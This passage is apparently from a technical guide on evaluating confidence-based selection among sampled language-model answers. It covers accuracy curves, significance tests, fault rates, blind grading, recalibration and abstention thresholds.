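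C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sample wins when the subset contains it and the other N − 1 samples all rank below it. Adding up these probabilities over the right samples gives the accuracy for that question.

The eight-sample pool from the first section, with the right answer A at ranks 2, 3 and 5, gives these results:

| Rule | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
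|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.1% | 0% |
| Top confidence | 37.5% | 50.0% | 44.3% | 0% |
| Oracle | 37.5% | 64.3% | 92.9% | 100% |

The accuracy of top-confidence selection rises at first and then collapses, because larger subsets are more likely to include the wrong sample at rank 1. A downturn like this in the average over all questions is the clearest warning of confidently wrong samples. If the curve is flat while the oracle's rises, the pools contain more right answers but selecting by score doesn't pick them out. A curve below the random line means that selecting by confidence is less accurate than choosing a sample at random.

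The average can also hide questions that get worse while others improve, so the team should list the questions on which choosing the most confident answer does worse at N = 64 than at N = 4. Reading the winning samples for those questions often takes less than an hour and may reveal a shared cause, such as a misread unit.

If the pool has 64 samples per question, there is only one possible subset at N = 64, so the last point on the curve is the noisiest. Drawing 128 samples per question reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

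### How many questions the comparison needs

When two rules choose from the same pools, any difference in their accuracy comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, only the vote is right on 60, only top confidence is right on 40, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 400. The vote leads by 20 questions, or 4 percentage points.

If the two rules were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The test statistic is therefore

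z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the vote's lead is about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the vote is probably better, but its lead could be tiny.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 12 are answered correctly only by the vote and 8 only by top confidence. The gap is again 4 points, but z is only 4/√20, or 0.9. Two equally good rules would differ by at least this much about half the time, so a team can't use such a test to choose a rule.

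Even 500 questions may be too few. If the true gap is 4 points and the rules disagree on a fifth of the questions, a test of that size reaches z = 2 only about half the time. Roughly 1,000 questions would raise that to about 80%. A team that can't collect that many should treat small gaps as ties and choose the simpler rule.

This calculation uses one result per rule for each question. When the curves average over many subsets, the team should instead take the difference between the rules' average results on each question and compute the standard error of those differences. Counting every subset as a separate result would make the test look far more precise than it is.

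### Step 3: measure the whole ranking and the top separately

Within-question discrimination is how often a right sample gets a higher confidence score than a wrong sample for the same question. It shows whether the score carries any information about which sample is right. Only questions with both right and wrong samples count towards it, and ties should count as half.

Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the pairs from all questions, which gives much more weight to questions whose samples are evenly split between right and wrong answers. With 64 samples, a question with 32 right answers contributes 1,024 pairs, while one with two right answers contributes 124. A second average that weights each question equally will show whether the result depends on a few evenly split questions.

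The team should then compute accuracy by rank, for example for rank 1, ranks 2 to 4, ranks 5 to 16 and the rest. Accuracy should fall steadily from the top rank to the bottom. If 70% of the samples at ranks 2 to 4 are right and only 55% of those at rank 1 are, the score is useful in general but unreliable at the very top. Weighting votes by confidence may still work with such a score. If discrimination is close to 50% and accuracy is about the same at every rank, the score isn't worth computing.

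Running the same tests with the samples ranked from shortest to longest is also worthwhile, because length is easy to measure and Mallappa's results suggest that it can sometimes work as well as a confidence score.

### Step 4: count the faults in what users would see

The team now compares the fault rate of the selected samples with the average rate across the whole pools, which is the rate a random choice would give. A program can flag missing answers, samples that hit the token limit, and repetition, measured as the share of four-word sequences that occur more than once. For length, the team needs to compare each sample with the median for its own question, because hard questions produce longer samples.

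Testers should set the cut-offs by reading random samples before they look at the selected ones. They should also run the pipeline with its filters on, to see what users will get, and again with them off, to see how much the results depend on the filters.

Suppose 0.5% of all samples are degenerate. The team would expect one or two among 300 random picks. If nine of the 300 selected samples are degenerate, the selection method is almost certainly picking them more often than chance would.

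If 1% of selections were degenerate, a test of 300 would still find none about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Finding none therefore leaves open a rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 1,000 bad outputs a day for a service that answers 100,000 questions a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same 95% confidence takes about 3,000 selections, each for a different question, with no degenerate outputs.

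### Step 5: grade the reasoning blind

For each question in a subset, a grader reads the most confident sample and one drawn at random from the rest of the pool. The two samples should appear in random order, and the grader shouldn't know which is which or see the scores. The grader can be a person or a judge model from a different family than the model under test.

To test whether confidence favours unsound reasoning behind right answers, the team should use only questions where the selected sample has the right answer, and compare it with a random sample from the others that are also right. The Phi-4-Reasoning traces showed that soundness and repetition need separate grades.

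The comparison is cheap with a small judge model. Pathak and colleagues paid about $4.75 for 5,400 gradings. At that rate, grading both samples for 50 questions costs about nine cents. They recommend their pooled score for a model's most confident traces as a check before deployment, but it takes 250 gradings for each model and task. Grading 50 pairs takes only 100 gradings and measures the effect of selection directly.

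However, fifty questions are only enough to detect a large effect. The spread of grades in their data suggests a standard error of about 5 points out of 100 with that many questions, so a fall of 13 points would show up clearly but a fall of 4 would not.

A judge model also needs checking against people on a sample of the traces, with at least two people grading each one. Asking them to name the fault is more useful than asking for a grade alone. In the blind reading by Taubenfeld and colleagues, responses that left out necessary calculations tended to have low confidence. Readers also doubted answers that wavered between several options, but wavering was not strongly linked to low confidence. Confidence might therefore help a team detect omitted steps but not indecision.

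### Step 6: fix the rule and confirm it

After these comparisons, the team chooses one score, one rule and one value of N, and tests that combination once on the confirmation set. Its result on the first set is likely to be too favourable, because the team used that set to choose the combination. If ten rules are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 2 points, the best of them will look about 3 points better than it is. Rules that share pools have related errors, which usually reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

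The team should write down what counts as success before the confirmation run. For example, it might require the rule to beat a random choice by at least 2 points, with no increase in degenerate outputs. If the rule fails, the team needs fresh questions to test another one, because trying rules on the same confirmation set until one passes doesn't confirm that the rule works.

Changing the model, prompt, temperature, token limit or output format can alter the ranking, so the pipeline needs a new test after each change. Rerunning a fixed set of a few hundred questions at every update will reveal large changes, but detecting small ones requires the full procedure.

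### Recalibrate the winner's score before using it

Because of the winner's curse, the selected sample's score overstates its chance of being right. This matters most when the product shows the score to users or uses it to decide when to *abstain* (decline to answer or pass the question to a person).

Suppose the pipeline answers only when the score is at least 0.9, and on some hard question 5% of samples score that high by luck. A single sample passes 5% of the time, so the threshold stops most bad answers. If the pipeline instead picks the highest-scoring of 16 samples, a bad answer passes 56% of the time. With 64 samples, that rises to 96%.

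In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for systems that let a model act without approval when its reported confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a task's true chance of success is below the threshold and the pipeline always picks the answer with the highest reported confidence. Among the picks that pass, the average squared gap between the reported confidence and the true chance never shrinks as the number of samples (N) grows. If the true chance is 0.5 and reports go up to 0.95, this average approaches 0.45², or about 0.20.

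The proof assumes that the chance of success is fixed for the task, so it doesn't apply directly when the most confident samples are better. The paper's experiment also doesn't show how large the effect is for top-confidence selection, because its selection rule used the right answers.

The team can correct this by calibrating on the winning answers. It runs the chosen rule on the labelled questions at the chosen N, records each winner's score and whether it was right, and fits a curve that maps the score to the chance of being right. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, the pipeline would then report 0.5 instead of 0.7.

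That number is accurate on average, but it doesn't help in deciding when to abstain, because it is the same for both questions. The pool's mean score can distinguish the two questions, and the share of samples that agree with the selected answer may too. Both are worth including when fitting the curve.

Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Xi and colleagues used isotonic regression to adjust Qwen3-14B's stated confidence in its single answers. On TriviaQA, which they used to fit the regression, the calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, it fell only from 0.542 to 0.274, which is still too high for the adjusted confidence to be much use to a user.

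To set a threshold for abstaining, the team should look at both the share of questions the pipeline answers and its error rate on them. If it answers 300 of 500 confirmation questions and gets 15 wrong, the error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If the team has promised users at most 5% errors, it needs a stricter threshold or a larger test.

No confidence threshold will catch every mistake. Xi and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When a model chose the same wrong answer every time, every kind of confidence they measured stayed high, at 0.65 to 0.89 on average. If such errors would do serious harm, the product needs an outside check however confident the model appears.

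### Choosing a rule by task

The table gives a starting point for each kind of task, but the test results may support a different choice. If a task's answers can be both compared with each other and checked, the pipeline can check the samples first and then take a vote among those that pass.

| Task | Start with | Possible use of confidence | Leave confidence out if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are comparable, such as numbers, multiple-choice options and short facts | Majority vote | Breaking ties or weighting votes | The weighted vote doesn't beat the plain vote on the confirmation set |
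| Output is checkable, such as code with tests or formal proofs | Run the check on every sample and return one that passes | Choosing among samples that pass | Its choices do no better than random passing samples on extra tests that the pipeline didn't use |
| Neither, such as essays and open-ended advice | A random sample that passes basic checks for missing or repetitive text | Choosing from the most confident tenth of the pool | Blind graders don't prefer its choices, or faults become more common |
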